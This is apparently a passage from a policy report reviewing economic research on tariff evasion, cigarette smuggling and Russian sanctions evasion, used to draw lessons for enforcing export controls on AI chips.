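An importer can evade a duty by declaring a lower price, fewer goods, or a different product that carries a lower rate. Fisman and Wei tested for false labels by adding to their regression the average tax on similar products, meaning the others in the same four-digit category. If importers relabel goods, the gap should be widest for a highly taxed product when similar products are lightly taxed, and the results fit this pattern. In the basic version, the slope on a product's own tax rose to about 6, while the slope on the tax on similar products was about −3.

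In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit furniture category differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least. In 1997 the government introduced uniform rates for furniture, which removed the incentive to declare seats as seat parts, and the difference in gaps shrank to about 3 per cent.

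Fisman and Wei repeated the analysis with quantities instead of values. A product's own tax no longer had a significant effect by itself. When they added the tax on similar products, the two taxes had roughly equal and opposite effects. Relabelling would produce this pattern because it moves units between categories without changing the total. The importers in these data seem mostly to have declared their goods under a false name or at a false price, rather than leaving them undeclared. Goods that also escaped Hong Kong's records wouldn't appear in the data.

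A false price is easier to defend when the true one is hard to establish. Economists distinguish between homogeneous goods, such as a grade of copper with a published price, and differentiated goods, such as clothes or machinery, whose price depends on brand and quality. VoxDev's *International Trade*, a review of the research, reports that evasion is especially common among differentiated goods. It draws on a 2008 study of ten transition economies by Beata Javorcik and Gaia Narciso, who found a link between tariffs and under-reported prices for differentiated products but not for goods in general. They explain in a later paper, *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*, that an honest customs officer struggles to judge what a differentiated product is worth, and a corrupt one has a plausible excuse for accepting a low figure.

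Traders can also evade tariffs by using a middleman in another place. About 23% of US exports to mainland China, by value, went through Hong Kong. The usual explanations are cheaper transport and the skill of Hong Kong's traders in matching buyers with sellers. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, proposed that some of these traders also specialized in getting goods into China without paying the full duty. China charged the same tariff on a product whether it came directly or through Hong Kong, so the detour had no lawful tax advantage and the tariff should not have affected the route.

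Fisman and colleagues tested this on exports from 29 countries between 1996 and 2001. Each extra percentage point of tariff was associated with a 0.29-point increase in the share of a product that travelled through Hong Kong. Raising the tariff from zero to the average of 19 per cent would add 5.5 points to an average share of about 23 per cent, so evasion would explain nearly a quarter of the indirect trade. When they compare each product only with itself over time, the estimate falls to 0.11, and evasion would explain about a tenth. The link disappeared for products that almost always entered China tariff-free, which is good evidence that the tariff was the motive. They note that evasion through Hong Kong works only if Chinese customs is corruptible, since the goods still have to get past it.

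### More inspections in the Philippines

These studies show that traders respond to the size of a gain. Dean Yang, an economist at the University of Michigan, studied how they respond to enforcement. In 1987 the Philippine government began hiring private firms to inspect imports before they left the country of origin. The inspectors reported each shipment's contents and value to the government, which made it harder for importers, and for customs officers who took bribes, to misstate them. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large orders into small batches or understated the value of shipments slightly over the limit.

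The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning. Inspections then applied only to goods from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, so Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared those goods with goods from everywhere else. Anything that affected all imports, such as better pay for customs officers, should have changed both groups alike, so he attributed the difference between their changes to the new limit. He found no sign that the two groups were already diverging in the 18 months before April 1990.

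The table gives the share of imports, by value, that arrived in each way. "Before" is November 1989 to April 1990, and "after" is November 1990 to February 1992.

| Type of shipment | Inspected economies, before | Inspected economies, after | All others, before | All others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Declared under $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
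| Sent to an export processing zone | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Export processing zones are areas where licensed manufacturers can import materials duty-free, to encourage exports. Shipments to these zones were also exempt from the inspections, and local informants told Yang that some of the goods leaked into the domestic market. His main estimate is that the reform cut the share of imports in the $500 to $5,000 range by 1.7 percentage points and raised the share going to the zones by 2.7 points.

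The combined share of the three types rose by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.3, so Yang concludes that he can't reject the possibility that total duty avoidance stayed the same. This doesn't show that it did, because the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. Some of the shift may also have been lawful, since a manufacturer who had been splitting shipments could have moved his factory into a zone. But importers may have found other methods that Yang couldn't observe.

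Importers didn't turn to the zones earlier, he argues, because the two methods had different kinds of cost. Splitting shipments cost little to start but added packaging, paperwork and risk to every batch. Using a zone meant setting up a licensed firm there, or finding one willing to collude, after which each shipment was cheap and customs checks were probably perfunctory. In his model, an importer who owes duty D on his goods and evades a fraction s of it earns

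D × s − k × s² − F

where F is the fixed cost of the method and k sets how fast the running cost rises as he evades more. The best fraction is D / 2k, which gives a profit of D² / 4k − F.

Suppose an importer owes $100,000 in duty. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a k of $100,000, so he would evade half the duty and make $25,000. A zone has a k of only $62,500 but costs $20,000 to set up. He would evade 80 per cent of the duty there but make only $20,000, so he splits shipments. If the government doubles the running cost of splitting, his profit from it falls to $12,500, so he moves to the zone and evades 80 per cent of the duty instead of 50. An importer who owes only $50,000 would lose money in a zone, so he keeps splitting shipments and cuts his evasion from 25 to 12.5 per cent of the duty.

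The same measure can therefore deter small evaders and push large ones into a more efficient method. The Philippine data fit this pattern, with larger shifts to the zones for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. For a product group such as paper, a tariff ten percentage points higher would have shifted a further 1.6 per cent of imports. The link with tariffs also weakens the rival explanation that importers were only trying to avoid inspection delays, since the delay didn't depend on the tariff.

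The reform lost money. Yang estimates that it brought in about $22 million in extra duty on small shipments over 15 months, but the additional inspections cost $28 million and the shift to the zones cost another $33 million in lost duty. Including some smaller items, the net loss was $36.8 million. Even if nobody had moved to the zones, the inspections would have cost more than the duty they recovered from small shipments.

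Displacement seems to be larger in customs fraud than in street crime, where earlier studies had mostly found it to be small. This may be because a firm that already handles paperwork and freight can switch methods more easily than a burglar can. Javorcik and Narciso also found displacement in 15 countries that joined the World Trade Organization between 1996 and 2008. Membership obliged customs officers to accept the price on the exporter's invoice in most cases, which left corrupt officers less room to agree on a false one. Before a country joined, a tariff ten percentage points higher was associated with a 6.5 per cent wider gap in reported prices. Afterwards that link disappeared, but importers under-reported quantities more, and total evasion didn't change. In Ecuador, which had negotiated a five-year delay in applying the rule, the link between tariffs and false prices lasted until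 the delay ended.

Corruption can similarly make physical barriers less effective. Kim and Tajima (2023), in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, argue that walls and patrols reduce smuggling only if smugglers aren't colluding with officials at the legal crossings. If they are, stricter enforcement along the rest of the border merely diverts the goods to those crossings.

### What carries over to a banned good

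The 3 per cent figure doesn't apply to AI chips. It measures how much more of an existing trade importers hide when the tax rises. Under a ban, smugglers have to hide all of the trade, so what matters is how many chips they move. Also, hardly any of Fisman and Wei's products carried a tax of 100 per cent, while a server that sells in China for twice its American price has a price gap of that size. Their slope would imply that the ratio of Hong Kong's recorded exports to China's recorded imports is almost 19 times as high for a product taxed at 100 per cent as for an untaxed one. That extrapolation isn't credible, especially as their results show evasion rising more slowly at high rates.

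Cause and effect are also harder to separate for chip smuggling. The Chinese government set each tariff, and evasion by a few importers didn't change it, whereas enforcement can widen the price gap on a smuggled server. An importer who finds evasion too risky can also pay the duty, which limits what he will spend on evading it. The buyer of a banned chip can't pay a duty instead, but a legal alternative such as renting a server abroad may similarly limit what he will spend on smuggling. The exemption results suggest that such an alternative can greatly reduce the incentive to break the law.

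The general finding that smaller gains mean less evasion is more likely to hold. *Displacing corruption*, a working paper, reports that bribes paid to customs officials for tariff evasion fell by 60 per cent after a cut in tariffs, though officials partly made up for the loss by extracting other kinds of bribe.

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal smuggling of banned goods, at least for antiques. Most countries forbid the export of old cultural objects without a permit, but American buyers can usually import them lawfully and duty-free, and risk seizure if they misdeclare them. Fisman and Wei (2009), in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, compared US records of antique imports with the exporting countries' own records for 162 countries between 1996 and 2005. More corrupt countries had wider gaps between the two (the correlation was 0.52 in 2000). The gap for toys,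 which also entered duty-free but faced no such export restrictions, was not linked to corruption, so careless record-keeping doesn't explain the pattern. Acciai, Belloni and colleagues have since found a persistent mismatch between import and export records for Italian cultural goods from 1994 to 2023.

AI chips have the same legal asymmetry, since exporting them to China is illegal but buying them there is not. An analyst could compare China's recorded server imports with the server exports other countries report sending there. The result would be much harder to interpret than for antiques, because customs codes classify servers by the type of machine rather than the chips inside, so banned and permitted models share a category. Fisman and Wei also warn that recorded imports exceed recorded exports for most goods, and that this method can show what smuggling correlates with but not how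 much of it there is.

Chip smugglers can relabel goods as tariff evaders do, but they need a similar product that can be lawfully shipped, such as an older server, rather than one with a lower tariff. Misstating the price doesn't directly help them, because the controls depend on performance rather than value. An expert who opens the machine can identify an H100, which is a standard product with a known specification, but the case looks ordinary to a customs officer from the outside.

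Chip smugglers also use detours. Hong Kong's traders had to get goods past Chinese customs, but China does not object to chips smuggled through Southeast Asia, so those smugglers need to deceive or bribe officials on the exporting side instead.

Yang's result probably transfers best to AI accelerators, because it depends on profit and the availability of other smuggling methods rather than on a tax. The November 2026 licence rule for Southeast Asia, for example, exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. If smugglers behave as Philippine importers did, small ones will give up while large ones pay the fixed cost of acquiring or corrupting an American-owned buyer. A sudden rise in sales to exempt buyers would be a sign of this, as the rise in shipments to the zones was in the Philippines. Checks that every route has to pass, such as those at the few firms that build the servers, should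 cause less displacement, because smugglers can't avoid them by changing countries.

The poor financial return on the Philippine inspections doesn't apply to AI servers. Each inspection cost at least $225, which is 45 per cent of the value of a $500 shipment. For a $500,000 server, $225 is less than 0.05 per cent of the value, and a $5,000 inspection by a specialist would cost 1 per cent.

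## Cigarettes, where governments cut the tax or policed the supply

Traders in the customs studies responded to the size of the gain and, in the Philippines, to inspections. Governments have tried changing each of these to reduce cigarette smuggling. Tax makes up most of the price of a pack in many places, so smugglers who avoid it can undercut lawful shops. Canada cut its tax in 1994. The United Kingdom kept its tax high and, from 2000, spent more on catching smugglers.

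### The Canadian tax cut

Between 1989 and 1993 Canada's federal and provincial governments raised the average cigarette tax from C$1.90 to C$3.50 a pack. Exports were exempt. *Estimating Price Elasticities When There is Smuggling* (Gruber, Sen and Stabile, 2002) describes how exports rose from less than 1.5 per cent of legal domestic sales before 1990 to about half by 1993. Smugglers brought nearly all of these cigarettes back, mainly through Indigenous reserves on the US border. If 50 cigarettes came back for every 100 that shops sold legally, smugglers supplied a third of what Canadians smoked, which is the usual estimate for the peak.

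The tax increase alone didn't produce this trade. Taxes and prices rose by similar amounts across the country from 1990 to 1993, but legal sales fell by 40 per cent in the five eastern provinces closest to the smuggling routes and by only 25 per cent in the other five, where smokers had much the same reason to buy contraband but less access to it.

Canada's federal government first tried to block the route with a tax of C$8 on each exported carton of 200 cigarettes, introduced in 1992. Exports immediately fell by 60 per cent, according to *Canada*, a World Bank case study (Schwartz, 2021). The tobacco industry lobbied against the tax and the government withdrew it. In February 1994 the government instead cut its excise tax from C$10.36 a carton to C$5.36, and cut it further in the five eastern provinces, which also reduced their own taxes. By April the combined cut in those provinces was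 between C$14 and C$21 a carton, and the price there had fallen by nearly half.

Exports collapsed that year. Birkett (2014), in *The Impact of Taxation Reduction on Smoking in Youth*, reports that by late 1994 legal sales had risen by 51 per cent in Ontario and 175 per cent in Quebec. Schwartz concludes that the government's measures effectively ended the smuggling of the early 1990s, and one independent estimate put contraband at about 10 per cent of consumption in the early 2000s. But the government had also brought back the export tax, which on its own had cut exports by 60 per cent in 1992, so the lower price can't fully explain the decline in smuggling.

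*The 1994 Tobacco Tax Cuts*, an analysis by the campaign group the Non-Smokers' Rights Association, put the federal revenue loss at C$656 million in the first year, more than twice what the government had predicted, and the combined federal and provincial loss at over C$1.2 billion. It estimated that Ontario lost 58 per cent of its tobacco revenue. That is consistent with the tax rates. Ontario cut its tax from C$13 a carton to C$3.40, so even with sales up by 51 per cent, its revenue should have fallen by about 60 per cent.

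Smuggling had also cost governments revenue. Total tobacco revenue fell from C$6.1 billion in 1991–92 to C$4.9 billion in 1993–94, by the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's count from public accounts. After the tax cut it fell to C$3.7 billion, and was still only C$4.3 billion in 1998–99. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen if smuggling had kept growing, but the provinces that kept their own taxes high collected about as much as before.

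Canadians also smoked more. The campaign group estimated that the total market, including contraband, grew by about 10 per cent in a year. Gruber and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −0.46, which implies that halving every price would raise consumption by more than a third. The actual rise was probably smaller because many smokers were already buying cheaper contraband.

Birkett used surveys of almost 400,000 Canadians to work out when people started smoking, and compared those born between 1977 and 1985 with slightly older people. He linked about 190,000 additional young daily smokers to the tax cut. But teenagers in his data were experimenting more with smoking from around 1992, two years before the cut, so cheap contraband probably accounts for some of the increase. A study sponsored by the tobacco industry found no meaningful change in smoking in 1994–95, but other researchers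 have seriously challenged it.

Canada's contraband share is therefore a poor measure of whether its tax cut worked. The closest equivalent to that cut for AI chips would be to license sales to China freely. Smuggling would dwindle because buyers would no longer need it, but China would end up with more chips.

### The British crackdown

The British government paid for scanners, customs officers and prosecutions from 2000. In 2006 Parliament also required manufacturers to avoid supplying tobacco in ways that made smuggling into Britain likely, with a penalty of up to £5 million.

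HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, judges the results by estimating tobacco consumption from independent surveys, working out the tax due on it, and subtracting the tax it received. HMRC's *Outputs for April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) put the gap for cigarettes at 16.9 per cent of the duty due in 2005–06 and 10.5 per cent in 2023–24. For hand-rolling tobacco the gap fell from 65.2 to 22.9 per cent. The illicit share of all tobacco was 21.7 per cent in 2005–06 and 16.6 per cent in 2019–20, according to HMRC's *Outputs for April 2020 to March 2021*. By 2023–24 it was 13.8 per cent, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store.

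The fall was far from steady. HMRC's *Tobacco tax gap estimates for 2016-17* gave these figures for the tax lost on illicit cigarettes, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Lower estimate | Central estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 2010–11 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 2011–12 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 2012–13 | 600 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| 2013–14 | 800 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
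| 2014–15 | 400 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 2015–16 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 2016–17 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,300 |

The central estimate halved by 2014–15 and then doubled within two years. Tax per pack rose over the period, so £1.8 billion meant fewer cigarettes in 2016–17 than it would have in 2005–06. The ranges are also so wide that many of the year-to-year changes could be noise.

Estimating the gap by subtracting one large total from another magnifies small errors. If smokers smoke 100 packs and pay duty on 87, the true gap is 13 per cent, but a survey that misses three of the packs would give a gap of about 10 per cent. HMRC's *Outputs for April 2023 to March 2024* first put the cigarette gap for 2022–23 at 6.9 per cent, and a year later HMRC revised it to 9.1 per cent. HMRC advises readers to rely on the trend more than on any single figure.

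HMRC credits its strategy for the decline, but general improvements in tax collection or data may explain part of it. According to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026), the gap for value-added tax fell from 14.1 per cent in 2005–06 to 6.6 per cent in 2024–25, a steeper proportional fall than the one for cigarettes. Britain also applied its strategy to the whole country at once, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison, as Yang had in the Philippines. The tax-gap figures begin five years after the strategy did, so they do not show what the first scanners and officers achieved.

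### Making manufacturers pay

Tobacco companies had supplied the Canadian smugglers. They exported cigarettes to duty-free warehouses in New York State and worked with the criminal networks that brought the cigarettes back. This let the companies sell at a low price and still make a considerable profit. They pleaded guilty and paid C$1.7 billion, about a third of the C$5.3 billion that the governments had claimed. Committee testimony on openparliament.ca dates the settlements to 2008 and 2010, at least 15 years after the smuggling peaked. At the 15 per cent discount rate used earlier, an offender would count a fine due in 15 years at about an eighth of its face value.

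The European Union tried to make tobacco companies pay sooner for smuggling. Philip Morris signed a first agreement in 2004, and British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco signed others in 2010 with the European Commission and every member state except Sweden. *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) reports that under the 2010 agreements, which run until 2030, the companies must vet their customers, track their products, report each year on compliance and pay the EU and its members, with extra payments when authorities seize their genuine cigarettes. A seizure is enough to trigger a payment, whereas an AI chip maker is generally liable for a customer's diversion of its chips only if it knew about it.

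How well such a payment deters depends on its size and on how often customs finds the goods. Suppose a manufacturer earns 50 cents on each pack sold to a smuggler, and customs seizes one smuggled pack in ten. The manufacturer loses money on the trade only if the payment exceeds $5 per seized pack.

The auditors found that neither the Commission nor the two companies had assessed the agreements' impact, and that the EU's anti-fraud office had never issued a notice of non-compliance. They concluded that the agreements' usefulness "has not been clearly demonstrated". Genuine cigarettes have become less common in seizures relative to counterfeits, which would be expected if manufacturers had tightened their supply. But criminals have also built more factories inside the EU, which would produce the same trend even if manufacturers had changed nothing. Such a factory lasts two to four months and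 can repay its cost within weeks.

If manufacturers closed off their supply, smugglers could switch to making their own cigarettes. Some reformers now propose a similar liability for chip sellers, which should be harder to get around because smugglers cannot make their own chips.

### Counting packs in the litter

Estimates of illicit trade usually rely on surveys of smokers. Some economists have counted empty packs instead, because nearly all American states require a stamp on each pack to show that the tax has been paid. In July 2007 David Merriman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, had teams pick up littered packs in 100 Chicago neighbourhoods and nearby areas. Taxes came to $4.05 a pack in the city but only $1.37 outside Cook County.

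Merriman (2010), in *The Micro-geography of Tax Avoidance*, reported that three-quarters of the littered packs from Chicago had no city stamp. He estimated that the $2.68 tax difference lowered the probability of a local stamp by almost 60 per cent, and that each extra mile from the border with the lower-tax state raised it by about 1 per cent. Merriman conceded in the University of Illinois at Chicago's *Litter Study Shows Chicago Misses 75 Percent of Cigarette Taxes* that people who litter may also be more willing to dodge taxes. But a separate survey of properly discarded packs suggested that the litter was representative.

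Merriman and Chernick later repeated the count in New York City before and after the state raised its tax from $1.50 to $2.75 a pack in 2008. The share of packs with a city stamp fell from 55 to 49 per cent straight away and was still 49 per cent 15 months later. That is a small response to such a large increase, perhaps because the New Yorkers who could easily avoid the tax were already doing so.

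A pack without a local tax stamp isn't proof of smuggling, because a Chicago smoker can drive to Indiana to buy cigarettes. In *Relative Tax Rates, Proximity and Cigarette Tax Noncompliance*, Wang, Merriman and Chaloupka (2016) tried to separate shoppers from traffickers using 2,116 discarded packs collected in 132 communities across the United States in 2012. On average, 21 per cent of a community's packs had no stamp or one from a place with a lower tax. Of the 303 such packs, 255 either had no stamp or came from more than 50 miles away, too far for most shopping trips. They infer that trafficking was important, though travellers probably dropped some of the packs and a few states don't use stamps.

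They also calculated how much tax a smoker in each community could save per mile of travel to a neighbouring state. Where the saving was 10 cents a mile higher, the share of packs that had escaped local tax was 3.1 percentage points higher. Among communities within 38 miles of a cheaper state, the difference was about 8 points once they left out two extreme cases. Other differences between communities could also explain these results, and some of the estimates lost statistical significance when they changed the model, but the link between tax savings and evasion was the most consistent result.

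### Price or weak enforcement

The litter counts are good evidence that price matters, but none of them compares places that police cigarettes differently. The most direct evidence that enforcement matters comes from Quebec, where contraband had grown again in the 2000s, this time mostly from factories on reserves. Quebec funded a coordinated programme to break up smuggling networks, and its finance ministry estimated that the illicit share fell from about 30 per cent in 2009 to less than 15 per cent in 2012. The share stayed down through three tax increases, and tobacco tax revenue rose from C$654 million in 2008–09 to C$1,026 million in 2013–14. Schwartz concludes that enforcement and tax administration matter much more than tax rates.

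That conclusion is probably too strong. One independent estimate for all of Canada fell from about 30 per cent in 2007–08 to as little as 11 per cent in 2011, so something besides Quebec's programme may have been reducing contraband. Statistics Canada's estimates fell much less, from 39 to 32 per cent. The provincial figures do show that a higher tax need not increase smuggling when a government also invests in enforcement.

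The Vienna research institute wiiw compared changes in cigarette tax with changes in the illicit share across the EU and found no clear pattern. The share fell in Romania, Croatia, Latvia and Lithuania as taxes rose, and it rose in Greece although the tax fell in real terms. This counts against the idea that tax increases automatically cause smuggling, but it doesn't show that price is irrelevant. A country may wait until smuggling is under control before raising its tax, or its neighbours may raise theirs at the same time, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

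Recent British figures are the best evidence that higher taxes feed the black market. Legal sales in 2025 were less than half their 2021 level, while every survey shows a much smaller fall in the number of smokers, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. Its *Legal tobacco sales halve in four years as black market booms* attributes the growth of the black market to seven duty increases since 2020, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 73 per cent and on rolling tobacco by 115 per cent. Tobacco revenue fell from £10.4 billion to £7.9 billion after 2021.

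The fall in legal sales is hard to reconcile with HMRC's estimate of a 13.8 per cent illicit share. If smokers bought 86 per cent of their tobacco legally in Britain in 2021, and total consumption has since fallen by a fifth, a 52 per cent drop in legal sales would leave legal sellers with only about 52 per cent of the market. Some of the missing sales are lawful purchases abroad, and travel restrictions may have inflated British sales in 2021 by making such purchases harder. HMRC's estimate also covers an earlier period, ending in March 2024. Even so, the illicit share in 2025 was probably well above 13.8 per cent.

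The industry's own figure is much higher. In a study commissioned by Philip Morris International, the accountancy firm KPMG estimated that 32.3 per cent of the cigarettes smoked in Britain in 2025 were counterfeit or contraband and that smokers had bought another 13 per cent legally abroad, Asian Trader reported. KPMG put the lost tax at £4.46 billion, while HMRC's figure for 2024–25 was £1.7 billion, which Japan Tobacco's British arm disputed (Asian Trader, *HMRC illegal trade cost estimate 'far too low', says JTI*).

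Manufacturers have an interest in high estimates, because they use the threat of smuggling to argue against higher taxes. Reviews cited by wiiw found that industry-funded studies typically exaggerate illicit trade, and the European Court of Auditors advises caution with KPMG's annual report. Many governments still rely on such studies. Only four EU member states told the auditors that they had official data for estimating the size of the market. In *New official estimate of the illicit tobacco market*, published by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, the Bath researcher Allen Gallagher said HMRC's figures showed that industry claims of a boom were unfounded. But HMRC also has an interest in the result, because it is estimating the success of its own strategy.

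Canada's experience in the early 1990s most clearly reconciles the two positions. Taxes rose everywhere, but smuggling surged where there was a route, and blocking that route with an export tax cut smuggling by more than half while the price gap remained. A price gap makes smuggling worth trying, and enforcement affects how many people can do it profitably. Chip smuggling probably works the same way, but Quebec's police could raid networks in their own province, while much of the route for diverted AI chips runs through countries where American agents can't make arrests.

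## Controlled electronics reaching Russia since 2022

Investigators have had similar trouble with electronics going to Russia, because most of the goods come from or through countries that did not join the export bans. BIS also writes and enforces the American controls on this trade, which ban goods including chips. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but economists can still follow the trade in some detail because most of its suppliers report what they send there.

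The European Union widened its export bans on 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most were in place by mid-March. They covered arms, advanced semiconductors, industrial machinery, some luxury goods and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The United States, Britain, Japan and others adopted similar bans, but China and Turkey did not. The bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). The US, EU, UK and Japan also keep a shared list of the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons. Its tiers run from integrated circuits for guided missiles to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

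### The detour through Central Asia and the Caucasus

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass from them into Russia with few checks. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, tested whether European goods were reaching Russia this way. They used monthly export records from the EU and Britain for 2017 to 2022 and identified 2,182 product categories that the EU had at least partly banned.

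Exports to the three countries could have risen for other reasons, such as the arrival of Russian emigrants. The researchers therefore compared how exports of banned goods and other goods changed after the bans, both to these countries and to the rest of the world. Suppose exports of ordinary goods to Kazakhstan rise by 40 per cent and exports of banned goods by 82 per cent, while exports of both to the rest of the world stay flat. The extra rise for banned goods is 30 per cent, since 1.82 / 1.40 = 1.30.

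The actual estimate for the three countries was also about 30 per cent. Exports of banned goods to Russia fell around 80 per cent more steeply than exports of other goods. Emigration is an unlikely explanation, because Georgia took in Russian emigrants on a similar scale but is outside the customs union, and its imports of banned goods did not rise faster than its other imports. The new routes took only two to four months to emerge.

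Some of the goods never reached the country named on their papers. RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions* describes Kazakh or Kyrgyz companies ordering goods that are unloaded on the way, where a Russian customer takes them over. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for such diversion by comparing exporters' records with importers' records, as Fisman and Wei had done to study tariff evasion. In one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded between 89 and 110 per cent of the exports that Europe reported sending them from 2017 to 2021, but only 30 per cent in 2022.

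With another year of data, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, estimated that about half of the additional exports to the three countries disappeared in this way. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Losses of dual-use goods then fell relative to losses of other goods, but did not stop. Member states were still responsible for enforcing the EU's rules, an arrangement that the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) criticised.

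Rerouted trade was small compared with the direct trade it replaced. Exports of banned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to the three countries rose by $4.3 billion between March and December 2022, less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The share was much higher for some products, and for portable computers the increase exceeded the fall in direct exports.

Russia made up about half of the loss in banned imports by buying from countries that had not banned the sales. Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs data up to the end of 2023, which record where each product was made and where it was shipped from. Imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports, while imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent. Total imports of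 banned products fell by 27 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the increase from friendlier countries consisted of goods made in countries that had banned their sale.

Researchers disagree about how far Russia switched to other manufacturers. Egorov and colleagues found little switching. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, in *Decision to leave*, estimated that industrial and dual-use goods under non-Western brands offset 23 to 39 per cent of the fall in Western trade, and that Western brands sold by intermediaries offset a further 20 per cent. The first study classifies goods by place of manufacture and the second by trademark, which may account for some of the difference.

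The latest figures, from the Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), show that the value of Russia's imports of the 50 priority types was down by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had increased its need for them. About 75 per cent now come from China, compared with 25–30 per cent before the war. These figures probably understate the trade, because they rely on what other governments report. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent in 2023, doesn't publish product-level figures.

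### Measuring the mark-up

Customs records don't usually give prices, but dividing a shipment's recorded value by its quantity gives a "unit value". Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76 per cent in value between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, according to Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. Their unit value therefore doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02). The unit value of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled.

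Prices can rise for reasons unrelated to sanctions, so Korhonen and Simola's *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (2025), a study from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared banned goods with other goods and sales to Russia with sales elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for buyers in other countries, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). This was a rise of about 72 per cent for Russian buyers relative to other customers. The study also found that the average price of controlled imports from 14 countries rose by 75 per cent while that of other imports didn't change, as Ukrinform reported in *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

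Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) measured the level of the mark-up rather than its growth in the Kyiv School's second tracker, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. For each type of good and each month, they divided the price Russia paid by the price everyone else paid. They capped extreme prices and averaged the results, weighted by quantity. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times as much as China's other customers were. But Russia had already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities.

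Taking all its suppliers together, Russia paid a premium of less than 50 per cent over the world price for most of the war. Its non-Chinese suppliers charged little or no premium in the two tiers with the most trade. The size of the premium also depends on the benchmark. If China sells a part for $35 to most customers and $140 to Russia, and the world average is $100, Russia pays 300 per cent more than China's other customers but 40 per cent more than the world average.

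| Source | Prices compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What China charges Russia and its other customers for priority goods, 2025 | About 300% higher for Russia |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers and the world price for priority goods | Under 50% higher for most of the war |
| The Moscow Times | Rise in Chinese prices for controlled goods, 2021 to 2024 | 87% for Russia, 9% elsewhere |
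| Ukrinform | Rise in prices of Russian imports from 14 countries, 2021 to 2024 | 75% for controlled goods, none for others |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Chinese dual-use and industrial goods against unbanned goods sold to Russia, up to 2023 | Extra rise of 10–15% |

The mark-up also varies by product and is smallest for integrated circuits and for wireless and other basic electronics. For computer-controlled machine tools, the Chinese premium was modest before the war and settled near 300 per cent in 2025. Russia used to buy most of these machines from Western countries and now has almost no supplier except China.

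Unit values can mislead because each customs category mixes cheap and expensive versions of a product. If Russia used to buy equal numbers of $10 and $30 sensors from China and now buys only the $30 ones, the unit value rises by half even though neither price has changed. This probably happened to some extent, since Chinese exporters moved into the upper end of markets that Western firms had left. The small estimate from Chupilkin and colleagues, which compares banned with unbanned goods going to the same country, is another reason not to read the 300 per cent figure as the effect of sanctions.

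A mark-up can reflect either the seller's risk or the buyer's lack of alternatives. The French research centre CEPII (2025) estimated that Russian import prices rose 12 per cent overall, with 3 points due to transport and insurance and 9 to higher prices charged by exporters. It concluded that exporters had mainly raised their profit margins. That looks more like market power than compensation for risk, and Chinese firms selling Chinese bearings to Russia generally break no Chinese law.

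Either way, an 87 per cent mark-up means that a fixed budget buys about 47 per cent fewer goods. Russia has responded partly by spending more. It spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings, for example, but bought 13 per cent fewer of them. A buyer with inelastic demand would behave this way, but the war also raised Russia's demand, and Western supplies disappeared.

### Pressure on banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury punish foreign banks for handling transactions for Russia's military industry. According to the National Law Review's *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (2023), a bank could have its property frozen or lose its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which it makes dollar payments. Penalties on foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions. According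 to the blogger jpkoning (2024), the Treasury listed around 1,200 Russian people and entities to avoid, but banks could still serve other Russian customers.

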